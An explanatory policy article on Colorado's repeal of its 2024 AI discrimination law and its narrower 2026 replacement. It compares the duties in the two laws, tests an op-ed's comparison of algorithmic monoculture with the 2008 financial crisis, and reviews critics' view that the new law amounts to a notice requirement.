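# Criticism and defense of Colorado's 2026 retreat from comprehensive AI regulation

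## What Colorado repealed and what it put in its place

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on artificial intelligence in the United States. Senate Bill 24-205 covered software that companies and public bodies use to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to, and whose rental application to accept. It would have required the makers and users of such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took effect. Lawmakers spent two years trying to revise it, postponed it once, and in May 2026 repealed it in favor of a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and gives people notice that software plays a part in a decision, an explanation if the decision goes against them, a way to correct wrong data, and in some cases human review.

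Some critics say the new law does little more than let people know that a machine was used to judge them. Others think it still regulates too much. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the law's supporters include the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group that calls it a compromise and a more workable approach, and an alliance of labor and consumer groups that calls it a good first step. Much of this disagreement is about what the repealed law and its replacement require, of whom, and when.

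### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the original law on May 17, 2024, with reservations. Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024), in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, reported that Polis urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law. Almost immediately, he signed a second letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office was to enforce the law, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor. According to The Colorado Sun, the three cited the technology industry's concerns and vowed to revisit the policy. The law's main sponsor and its future enforcer had thus conceded that the text would change before any company had to comply.

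Rodriguez introduced a revision of the 2024 law, Senate Bill 25-318, on April 28, 2025, with little more than a week of the session left. The bill would have delayed the most resource-intensive duties until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers, up from 50 in the 2024 law. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reports that technology companies opposed it anyway, partly because they had had only a week to read it. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the labor federation Colorado AFL-CIO, told the committee that industry had got 90% of what it wanted. On May 5 Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve the bill, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) records that it did so by a vote of 5-2.

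Polis put the subject before lawmakers again in August 2025, in a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the industry looked close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez then gave up on changing the law's substance and only moved its start date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The delay passed the House 48-14 and the Senate 29-3. Nearly all the "no" votes came from Democrats who wanted the law to start on time. Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the 2024 law, took her name off the delay bill and accused the large technology companies of refusing to accept any liability. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025).

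The breakthrough came from a working group that Polis appointed, with members from technology, business, labor and the law. It started work in October 2025 and backed a framework unanimously in March 2026, Government Technology reported, though Titone noted at the time that many of the "yes" votes came with caveats. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) describes a framework in which developers would document their tools for the organizations that use them, and those organizations would give notice and explain what part the tool had played. The two sides would share liability according to their part in what went wrong, and the attorney general would write rules on what people receive after a bad outcome. All of these provisions went into the 2026 law in some form.

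The bill went from introduction to signing within two weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It was introduced on May 1, 2026. The Senate passed it 34-1 on May 7, the House passed an amended version 57-6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 34-1 on May 12. Polis signed it on May 14. By then the AI company xAI had sued in federal court to block the 2024 law, and Weiser had agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

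The vote margins overstate enthusiasm for the law. Rodriguez said of it, "Everybody lost and everybody won." Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, told The Colorado Sun that the bill did "nowhere near enough," but he voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none.

### The duties side by side

Both laws divide duties between developers, which make or sell the technology, and deployers, the employers, lenders, schools and other bodies that use it to make decisions about people. Both apply to consequential decisions, meaning decisions about whether, and on what terms, a person gets things like a job, a loan or a home. The 2024 law targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.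 The table compares the main duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management program | Deployers run a program to identify, document and reduce those risks, and review it regularly | None |
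| Impact assessment | Deployers complete one at least yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None; deployers keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice before the decision | Deployers notify the person directly and state the system's purpose, a plain description and a contact | Deployers give clear notice that they use the technology, with instructions for learning more; a public posting is enough |
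| Explanation after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, how and how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data; no deadline | Within 30 days: a description of the decision and the technology's role, a way to request more, and the person's rights |
| Correction | An opportunity to correct any incorrect personal data that the system processed | On request, instructions for obtaining personal data and correcting factual errors; scores and predictions stay as they are |
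| Human review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | On request, meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Developer documentation | Uses, training data, limitations, and how the developer tested for and reduced discrimination; a public summary; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, instructions for use and review; notice of material updates |
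| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after a 60-day chance to cure until 2030 |

The top three rows were the core of the 2024 law. A deployer had to use reasonable care. If it also ran the risk program, completed the assessments and met the law's other requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Each assessment had to include an analysis of whether the system posed a risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. The deployer also had to check every year that the system was not discriminating, and if it found that the system had, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. The attorney general could also demand the paperwork.

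The 2026 law keeps none of these requirements. Discrimination by software remains as illegal as discrimination by a manager, because the law leaves Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes in place. It also adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. But it does not require companies to look for discrimination before someone complains. Developers must disclose the risks they know about, but they have no duty under this law to look for others.

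Under the 2024 law, a rejected person would have received the principal reasons for the decision. The 2026 law instead requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. An employer could accurately write that a tool ranked the applications and that recruiters read the highest-ranked ones, without telling the applicant why theirs ranked low. The attorney general must write rules on these disclosures by January 1, 2027, and they may narrow this gap. The rules were still an interim draft in late October 2026, when Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

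The 2026 law still requires more than notice. The Colorado Sun, reporting the final vote, wrote that companies would "just have to notify consumers" and allow an appeal. That leaves out the disclosure after an adverse outcome, the correction of data and the documents that developers must give deployers. The new law is also firmer than the 2024 law on two points. It sets a 30-day deadline for the explanation, where the 2024 law set none, and it defines meaningful human review, where the 2024 law said only "human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to override the decision, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the output.

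### Which decisions count

Coverage under the 2026 law depends on three conditions, and a tool has to meet all of them.

1. The tool must be automated decision-making technology (ADMT): technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. A fixed points formula in ordinary software appears to meet it, with no machine learning involved.
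2. The decision must concern education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. Legal services were on the 2024 list and have gone. Employment now means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out independent contractors.
3. The output must materially influence the decision. It has to be a more than trivial factor ("non-de minimis", in the statute's phrase), and it has to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or screening people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

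The third condition matters most. Under the 2024 law, an AI system's output only had to assist in the decision and be *capable* of altering the result, but now it has to affect the result. A bank whose loan officers see a risk score but demonstrably ignore it would probably have fallen under the old test and would probably escape the new one. The deployer will usually be the first to judge whether its use of a system meets the new test, since outsiders rarely see how a loan officer or recruiter used a score. The legislature gave the attorney general power to write presumptions and examples on this point.

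The test is still broader than California's, which takes effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system is out of scope if a qualified person analyzes its output and can change the decision. Colorado's law can cover a tool that only assists a human decision-maker.

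Long lists of exclusions then narrow the scope. They exempt calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning, as well as tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reader and produce no score or inference that sways the outcome. They also exempt a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids that use. The definition of a consequential decision excludes advertising, content moderation, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and low-stakes matters such as routine scheduling.

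The 2026 law lists insurance and health care among the fields it covers, but much of what insurers and hospitals do falls outside it. An insurer subject to Colorado's existing statute on insurers' algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business, as it did under the 2024 law. Hospitals, health plans and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are mostly exempt except when they make employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice and make fuller disclosures when software decides who qualifies for financial assistance. Their exemption under the 2024 law was much narrower. Medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration are also exempt.

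In other respects the 2026 law reaches further than its predecessor. The 2024 law treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its regulators already examined it under AI standards at least as strict, but the 2026 law drops that provision. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the loss of such conditional exemptions extends the law to many entities that had so far avoided state regulation of this technology. Lenders can, however, comply with the notice requirement by using a notice they already send under federal credit law, provided it also contains what the Colorado law requires.

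The repeal also removed the exemption for small deployers, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the duties now apply to organizations of any size. The effect is limited because the 2024 exemption, for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, was conditional and covered only the risk program, the impact assessment and a public statement on their website. No deployer has those duties now. Small firms would have owed notices, explanations and appeals under the old law too.

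### Limits inside the new rights

Each of the rights in the 2026 law comes with a qualification, and critics and defenders both build on these.

A deployer can meet the duty to give notice before a decision without messaging the person concerned, by maintaining a prominent public notice where it deals with consumers, such as a link near an application form. The 2024 law required deployers to notify the consumer directly and allowed other means only where they could not.

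The statute requires human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" but does not define the phrase. The 2024 standard was technical feasibility, which would have excused very little, since a person can nearly always reread an application. The new standard allows cost to be considered. An employer that rejects 40,000 applicants a year could argue that it cannot reconsider each one who objects. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the attorney general's rules and perhaps eventually on a court.

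The right to correction covers facts, such as a salary figure or an address, but the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute, protects residents only in their personal and household dealings. The 2026 law sets that restriction aside so that workers and job applicants can also use the correction procedure.

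A deployer may withhold trade secrets from a consumer as long as it discloses that it is withholding something. The 2024 law also allowed withholding, but the deployer had to give its basis for doing so. Under the new law, a deployer has to provide details about the tool and its data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them, and the developer may withhold its own trade secrets.

### A rejected applicant under each law

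Suppose an accountant in Pueblo applies for a job at a Colorado company with 200 employees. The company has bought a tool that scores résumés, and its recruiter opens only the 30 highest-ranked of 400 applications. The tool misreads a date on the accountant's résumé, infers a three-year gap in employment, and ranks the application 212th, so the company sends a rejection.

Both laws cover this case because the tool computes a ranking from personal data, the decision is about employment, and the ranking determined which applications a human saw.

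Under the 2024 law, the company would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment of the tool before the accountant applied. The assessment would have had to analyze whether the tool might disfavor, say, older applicants or women. Before deciding, the company would have had to tell the accountant directly that an AI system would be a substantial factor in the decision, and describe the system and its purpose. After the rejection, it would have had to give the principal reasons, including how much the ranking contributed and what data went into it. If the company had done this properly, the accountant should have learned about the supposed gap in employment. The accountant could then have corrected the date and appealed, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. The accountant would have had no right to read the impact assessment. The attorney general could demand it,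 but the law shielded it from public-records requests.

Under the 2026 law, the company does not need an assessment or a program. Before the decision, it must give notice that it uses covered technology in hiring. A conspicuous link beside the online application form is enough, though an applicant in a hurry may never click it.

Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must provide a plain-language description of the decision and what the tool did. It must also provide instructions and a simple process for requesting more information, and explain the rights to correction and human review. It does not have to volunteer that the tool detected a gap.

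The accountant must ask for further details. The company must then supply the tool's name, its version number if it has one, its developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed these details on. The accountant can also request instructions for obtaining and correcting the personal data itself, and would most likely discover the wrong date by seeing that data. The accountant can then have the date corrected, but has no right to have the 212th-place ranking changed.

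Human review could rescue the application. If review is commercially reasonable, a trained person with power to reverse the rejection must look at the available primary evidence, here presumably the résumé, and may not simply adopt the ranking. A company of this size would struggle to call that unreasonable for one qualified applicant with a documented error. But the law guarantees only reconsideration, not a particular result, and it sets no deadline for the review, so the job may be gone by then. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the legislature's staff (Vivek, 2026), lists a 30-day deadline for deployers to respond to consumer requests. In the enacted text, the 30 days are the time a company has after the decision to make its first disclosure, and the section on human review contains no such limit.

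If the company ignores the request, the accountant cannot sue under the 2026 law and can only complain to the attorney general. The accountant could still sue for discrimination under the older statutes, but would have to suspect discrimination first. Neither the notice nor the 30-day disclosure has to include any comparison of how the tool treats different groups of applicants.

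## The Westword op-ed and its comparison with the 2008 financial crisis

On June 7, 2026, about three weeks after Polis signed the new law, the Denver newspaper Westword published an opinion piece whose main complaint is the missing explanation in the accountant's case. *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* (Samayoa, 2026) compares the software that now helps decide loans, insurance claims and job applications with the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and pension funds bought those securities without knowing what was in them, and learned too late that they were all exposed to the same bad loans.

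### The argument and its author

Samayoa's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Lenders, insurers and employers decide about people with models that they do not have to explain, and often cannot explain, because they bought them from vendors they never audited.
2. Many of these institutions rent their models from the same few vendors.
3. When such a model is wrong, it will therefore be wrong at every institution that uses it, at the same time.
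4. The models make so much money that nobody inside the institutions wants to examine them.
5. Colorado's 2024 law would have forced companies to explain their decisions, and the 2026 law does not.

Samayoa concludes that hidden risk is building up across the economy, as it did in American finance before 2008, and that Colorado has given up its means of exposing that risk.

The complaint about Colorado law and the prediction of a crash are independent. Someone who loses a job opportunity without being told why has a grievance even if no other employer uses the same software. A shared model could also exclude the same people everywhere, even if every company explained every decision.

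Samayoa also has a commercial interest in the subject. The op-ed names Samayoa's company, AI Clear, which grades businesses on how openly they disclose their use of AI, and twice directs readers to its website, but does not mention what the company sells. In *AI Clear*, an interview by Chowdhry for the business site Pulse 2.0, Samayoa said that companies do not pay for their grades. AI Clear instead sells certification audits, which start at $15,000, and portfolio monitoring for investors and other institutions, at roughly $25,000 to over $200,000 a year. Samayoa expects more potential buyers as more states pass disclosure laws. Samayoa's interest is also personal, since the company began, by Samayoa's account, with a visa petition that the US government denied in March 2026, in a letter that read "as though a system had reached the conclusion and a person had signed it."

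None of this makes the argument wrong, and most of its steps can be checked.

### What the two laws made companies explain

The op-ed is right about the main difference between the laws. The Colorado General Assembly replaced a duty to give "the principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision with a duty to describe the decision and the technology's role in it.

Suppose a landlord in Aurora rejects a renter's application because of a tenant-screening score. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to write something like, "The main reason was an eviction filing from 2021, which the screening company took from court records." Under the 2026 law, it may be enough to write, "A screening tool scored your application, and we do not rent to applicants who score below 600." If the eviction filing belongs to another person with the same name, the renter could see the mistake in the first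 letter but, with only the second, would have to request the underlying data to find it.

Samayoa goes too far, however, in complaining that companies need not disclose "the actual model logic a person could use to contest an outcome in court." The 2024 law did not require that either. The reason for a decision is a fact about the applicant, such as the eviction filing, while the model's logic is the procedure that turns the filing and the other inputs into a score. The 2024 law expressly allowed deployers to withhold that procedure if it was a trade secret. Only the attorney general could have sued under the 2024 law, though a person could have used the stated reasons in a claim under another statute.

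The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review in the 2026 law requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output." A landlord who offers such a review must therefore be able to get the factors behind a renter's score, presumably from the vendor. The law does not give the renter those factors, which is odd because the renter is the person most likely to notice that one is false. The attorney general's draft rules address principal reasons and may change this.

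The op-ed also predicts that, unlike in 2008, there will be no paper trail, but this is too strong. Developers must keep version identifiers, changelogs and the update notices they send to deployers for at least three years, and deployers must keep whatever records they need to show that they complied. An investigator could probably work out which version of a tool a landlord was using in a given month, but it is much less certain that the records would explain a particular refusal.

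The repeal made little difference for one of Samayoa's examples, the insurer that refuses to pay a claim. The 2024 law exempted insurers covered by Colorado's separate algorithm statute, so it would not have given their policyholders a right to the principal reasons for a refusal either.

### The reasons lenders already have to give

Loans are the op-ed's leading example, and they are where the repeal matters least, because federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals.

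The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which federal regulators apply through Regulation B. A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or state that the applicant may request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The official commentary on the regulation, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), calls for the principal reasons, the same phrase that Colorado used in 2024. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also states that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant," so a letter can give length of employment as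 a reason without stating what length would have been enough.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit score. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the notice must then include the score, the range of possible scores, the date, and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The applicant also learns of the right to get a free credit report and dispute errors in it.

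A Coloradan whom a bank turns down in 2027 will still be entitled to reasons about as detailed as those the 2024 law would have required. That law would also have required the bank to disclose how much the AI system contributed to the decision and where the system's data came from. Neither set of rules requires the bank to explain the model's logic.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complicated for them to identify those reasons accurately. This is nearly the situation Samayoa describes. The circular was the plainest official statement that an opaque model does not exempt a lender from the federal duty to give reasons, but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with many other documents. The duty itself remains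 in Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns that duty.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover hiring or ordinary apartment rentals, so rejected job applicants and renters do lose something without the 2024 law's requirement that they be told the principal reasons for a decision. The op-ed would have been stronger if it had led with these applicants and renters.

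### What an AI Clear grade measures

The only data in the op-ed are AI Clear's own. Samayoa reports that no company across seven regulated domains scored higher than a B, and that companies disclose the least in the sectors where decisions matter most to people.

According to the interview, the registry covers more than 500 companies and grades them from A+ to F on a published five-part rubric. The rubric draws on two voluntary standards for managing AI risk, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2024 law named the same standards as benchmarks for a deployer's risk program, so its repeal removed a possible legal reason to buy the kind of audit AI Clear sells.

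AI Clear first scored companies by hand. It now uses software that collects and scores public evidence, and at the time of the interview it was still checking a sample by hand to make sure the automated scores matched expert judgment. Companies can appeal their grades, and Samayoa was setting up a committee, separate from the chief executive, to oversee the method. These steps were sensible but unfinished. Samayoa does not explain, in the op-ed or the interview, how AI Clear chose the 500 companies or how it decided which sectors' decisions matter most. The grades cannot be generalized to American business as a whole without knowing how the companies were chosen, and the claim that disclosure falls as the stakes rise depends on how AI Clear ranked the sectors.

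Even a perfectly reliable grade would measure only what a company publishes. A lender might earn an A for documenting its model in detail on its website, even if the documentation showed that the model wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in five. A small credit union with a simple, accurate scorecard might get an F because it published nothing about it online, even though a borrower would be better off there.

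Samayoa has designed a study that could connect grades to harm. It checks whether businesses that regulators acted against over AI from 2022 through 2025 have grades below a B. As described, the test is too easy to pass. If no company in the regulated sectors scores above a B, and most score lower, most companies that faced enforcement will score below a B even if disclosure is unrelated to misconduct. The study would need to compare them with similar companies that regulators did not act against. Samayoa had not published the study at the time of the interview.

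Neither Colorado law was in force in June 2026, so the registry mostly records what companies disclose when no state law of this kind requires them to. The grades suggest that they disclose little, which does support one step of the argument.

### One model, many decisions

The claim that errors will occur everywhere at once has research behind it, although Samayoa cites none. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop and can all lose it to one disease.

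Suppose that 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and that each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, all five will refuse, on average, one person (0.1⁵ × 100,000). If all five use the same model and cutoff, they will all refuse the same 10,000 people. The middle row of the table assumes that a fifth of each lender's mistakes come from a flaw all five share, and that the rest are independent.

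| | Wrongful refusals in total | People refused at least once | People refused by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 50,000 | about 41,000 | 1 |
| One-fifth of mistakes shared | 50,000 | about 36,000 | about 2,000 |
| One shared model | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total number of wrongful refusals is the same in every row, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people. Someone refused once can borrow elsewhere, while someone refused five times cannot. Real lenders probably fall between the extremes. They draw on the same few credit bureaus, so their mistakes were never independent, but they also set their own cutoffs and add their own data.

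Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing components has this effect in practice. They studied outcome homogenization, their term for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. On standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, systems that shared training data reliably produced more of it, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. When the systems instead shared a foundation model, a large general model that each user adapts to a particular task, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how the model was adapted. That finding counts against Samayoa's assumption that the same "architectures" bring the same risk, because two lenders can build on one vendor's model and still make different mistakes.

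The op-ed names no vendors and gives no market shares, so it does not establish how many lenders, insurers and employers share vendors. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) offers some support for the op-ed's argument. It describes monocultures as increasingly common in hiring, lending, health care and criminal justice, partly because few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems, and cites federal agencies that use the same résumé-screening service.

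*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that self-interest can lead companies to use the same algorithm rather than diversify. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a ranking from a single vendor, and every ranking contains random error. The firms choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

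Suppose at first that the vendor's ranking is no more accurate than a firm's own. If both firms use the vendor, the one that chooses second has to take the next name on the same flawed list. It would do better with its own ranking, which evaluates the remaining candidates independently. This advantage shrinks as the vendor's accuracy improves, until a firm whose rival uses the vendor does equally well with either ranking. It would then lose nothing by returning to its own. If its rival did the same, the rival would choose less accurately and leave better candidates behind, so both firms would do better than if both used the vendor. But once the vendor becomes slightly more accurate, each firm prefers the vendor's ranking whatever the other does. Both adopt it, and on average both hire worse people than if neither had.

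Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof assumes two things about ranking errors. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice. Second, a firm benefits when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that leaves everyone worse off. They do not show that every shared algorithm does so, and in their model a nearly perfect one would benefit both firms.

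This result supports the op-ed's point about incentives better than the op-ed itself does. Samayoa assumes that institutions prefer not to look because they are making money. That is plausible for an insurer, which saves money when it wrongly denies a claim, but less plausible for a lender, which loses interest income when it refuses someone who would have repaid. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms adopt the shared algorithm even though none of them is greedy or careless. The resulting harm, however, is a steady loss of quality in ordinary times and does not build toward a crash.

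*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a quick analogy with agriculture should not persuade anyone that monoculture is bad. It gives more weight to the objection that using a single algorithm yields less information than using several. For example, if every lender refuses the same people, no lender observes whether they would have repaid, so any mistaken refusals never show up in anyone's data.

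Market forces may also reduce monoculture, or fail to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which language models make choices for shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The models agreed as strongly on the first day as earlier theory predicts, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the models. The paper also describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer (2026), in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded them for differing, whereas human subjects diversified. Freight is very different from consumer credit, but if the freight result carries over, a rule that changes how lenders compete or share data might reduce monoculture more than a rule about explanations.

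### Where the comparison with 2008 fails

The comparison has a precedent. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote of the post-recession financial system that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed." Lenders had come to judge borrowers in similar ways, so they misjudged them at the same time.

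But they were wrong in the opposite direction. Before 2008, lenders approved too many loans, and banks used borrowed money to hold those loans as assets. Leverage and contagion then turned bad mortgages into a general collapse. A bank that has borrowed $30 for every dollar of its own is insolvent once its assets lose about 3% of their value. Banks in trouble sold what they could, which pushed down the prices of similar assets at other banks, and creditors who could not tell which banks were sound stopped lending to all of them.

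A wrongful refusal does not start such a chain, because it creates no asset and does not weaken other lenders' balance sheets. The applicant bears most of the loss, and the lender forgoes some profit. If nobody would lend to ten thousand people, that would be a serious injustice and perhaps, over time, a drag on the local economy, but it would not cause a bank run.

The comparison works much better for wrongful approvals. If many lenders used one model that underestimated the risk of default, they would all hold bad loans at once, and those that had borrowed heavily could fail together. Neither Colorado law was written to address that danger. Both offer explanations and appeals to people who have received an adverse decision, and a borrower who gets a loan too easily has no such decision to appeal. Guarding against a shared underestimate of default is the job of bank regulators, through their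 capital rules.

The analogy understates the problem in one respect, because a shared model's wrongful exclusions are harder to notice than the falling value of mortgage securities, which had become impossible to ignore by 2008. The people excluded are scattered and rarely know of one another, and each may reasonably assume that they are at fault. Such a failure could continue for years without anything that looks like a crisis.

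### Whether the repealed assessments would have caught a shared error

The op-ed treats the 2024 law as the tool that would have revealed how opaque AI systems work. For errors shared by many institutions, the law's impact assessment mattered more than its letter to the consumer, but it was poorly suited to exposing those errors.

The law required each deployer to assess its own use of a system. Every lender in the table above has an error rate of 10%, so an assessment of one lender would look the same whether the lenders' mistakes were independent or shared. Telling the difference would take a comparison of the lenders' decisions about the same people, which the law did not require. The attorney general could have demanded assessments from several companies, but those assessments would have contained summaries of data, metrics and safeguards, not lists of rejected applicants.

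The assessments also had to cover only one kind of error, algorithmic discrimination. A model that penalizes people who have recently changed their phone number could shut the same borrowers out of every bank in the state without disfavoring any protected group. The deployer might have found the flaw while compiling the required list of its system's metrics and known limitations, but it had no duty to look for it. Bommasani and colleagues found that homogenization is generally stronger for individuals than for groups, which suggests that assessments built around groups would have missed much of it.

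When a shared error affected a protected group, the 2024 law had advantages. If one customer credibly reported discrimination, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and all its other known customers. That provision treated a vendor's clients as exposed to a common fault, as Samayoa asks, and the 2026 law has no direct equivalent. Its loss matters more because of a federal change. Cooley reports that since July 21, 2026, Regulation B no longer includes the "effects test," under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. The assessments under Colorado's 2024 law would have had to consider unlawful impact as well as intent.

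In one respect, the 2026 law is more useful for finding shared errors than the 2024 law it replaced. A rejected person can request the tool's name and developer, neither of which the 2024 law required deployers to disclose. Someone refused by five lenders could ask all five and discover that the same product had scored every application. A consumer group that gathered a few hundred such answers could begin to map which vendors supplied the tools for which decisions in Colorado. But the law does not assign anyone to collect this information, and rejected people receive it only if they ask.

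## The charge that a notice does not protect anyone

Most of what the 2026 law offers people comes after a decision has gone against them, and much of it only if they ask. Many critics object to this approach more than to any particular omission from the rejection letter. In their view, the state has stopped requiring companies to prevent harm and has left people to find out for themselves whether something went wrong.

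### Who made the charge

The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, gave the bluntest descriptions of it. When the bill appeared, he told The Colorado Sun that it was "more of a notice bill" than the 2024 law. Four days later, he told a Senate committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements," according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). He had a reason to make the duties sound light, since he was then arguing that companies would not need a grace period for violations after 2030.

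Others described the bill in similar terms. A Denver Post story, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), called it "effectively a notification bill." Lawyers who advise companies agreed. Evans, Gage and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Colorado Enacts New Narrower, Less Burdensome AI Law* that the act shifts the law's focus away from prevention. In July, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) called it a "lighter disclosure-focused framework."

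Critics object to this shift. On the day Polis signed the bill, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), which lists the "important safety and testing requirements" that lawmakers had removed: the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who advises on policy at a New York University center for business and human rights, told the Denver Post that dropping the assessments was "the wrong choice" and left a "very limited" law.

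Dennis Dougherty, executive director of the Colorado AFL-CIO, told a House committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but was "not something that protects Colorado workers properly from harms," according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

Several groups had already asked for changes at the Senate hearing on May 5, though nobody testified against the bill. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year. Robert Lindgren, the AFL-CIO's communications director, said that workers would have fewer protections without the risk analyses and annual reports. Jade Kelly, president of the union CWA Local 7799, focused on the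 60 days companies get to fix a violation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) also lists Consumer Reports and Towards Justice, a workers' legal group, among those who testified to amend the bill.

Adam Klein, managing partner of a law firm that represents workers, came closest to saying that a notice protects nobody. Klein argued in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) that AI is now so common that telling people they are dealing with it is unlikely to protect them much. But Klein also expected disclosures to accumulate until there is "a reckoning" for companies whose tools discriminate.

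These critics claim that the law requires only a notice, that it moves the burden from the company to the individual, and that nobody now has to look for bias before using a system.

### More than a notice

The law requires more than a notice. Even EPIC's statement mentions the rights to correct data and, in some cases, to get human review.

The law also keeps a small preventive element. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known harmful uses, when not to use it, and how to monitor it. An employer might learn from this documentation that a tool misreads résumés translated from Spanish, and stop using it for them before anyone loses a job as a result. The Sum & Substance reported that Representative Jennifer Bacon, a co-sponsor, told the House committee that developers needed to explain their systems more to the deployers responsible for using them correctly than to the attorney general.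 But the law does not require deployers to follow the instructions or monitor the tool.

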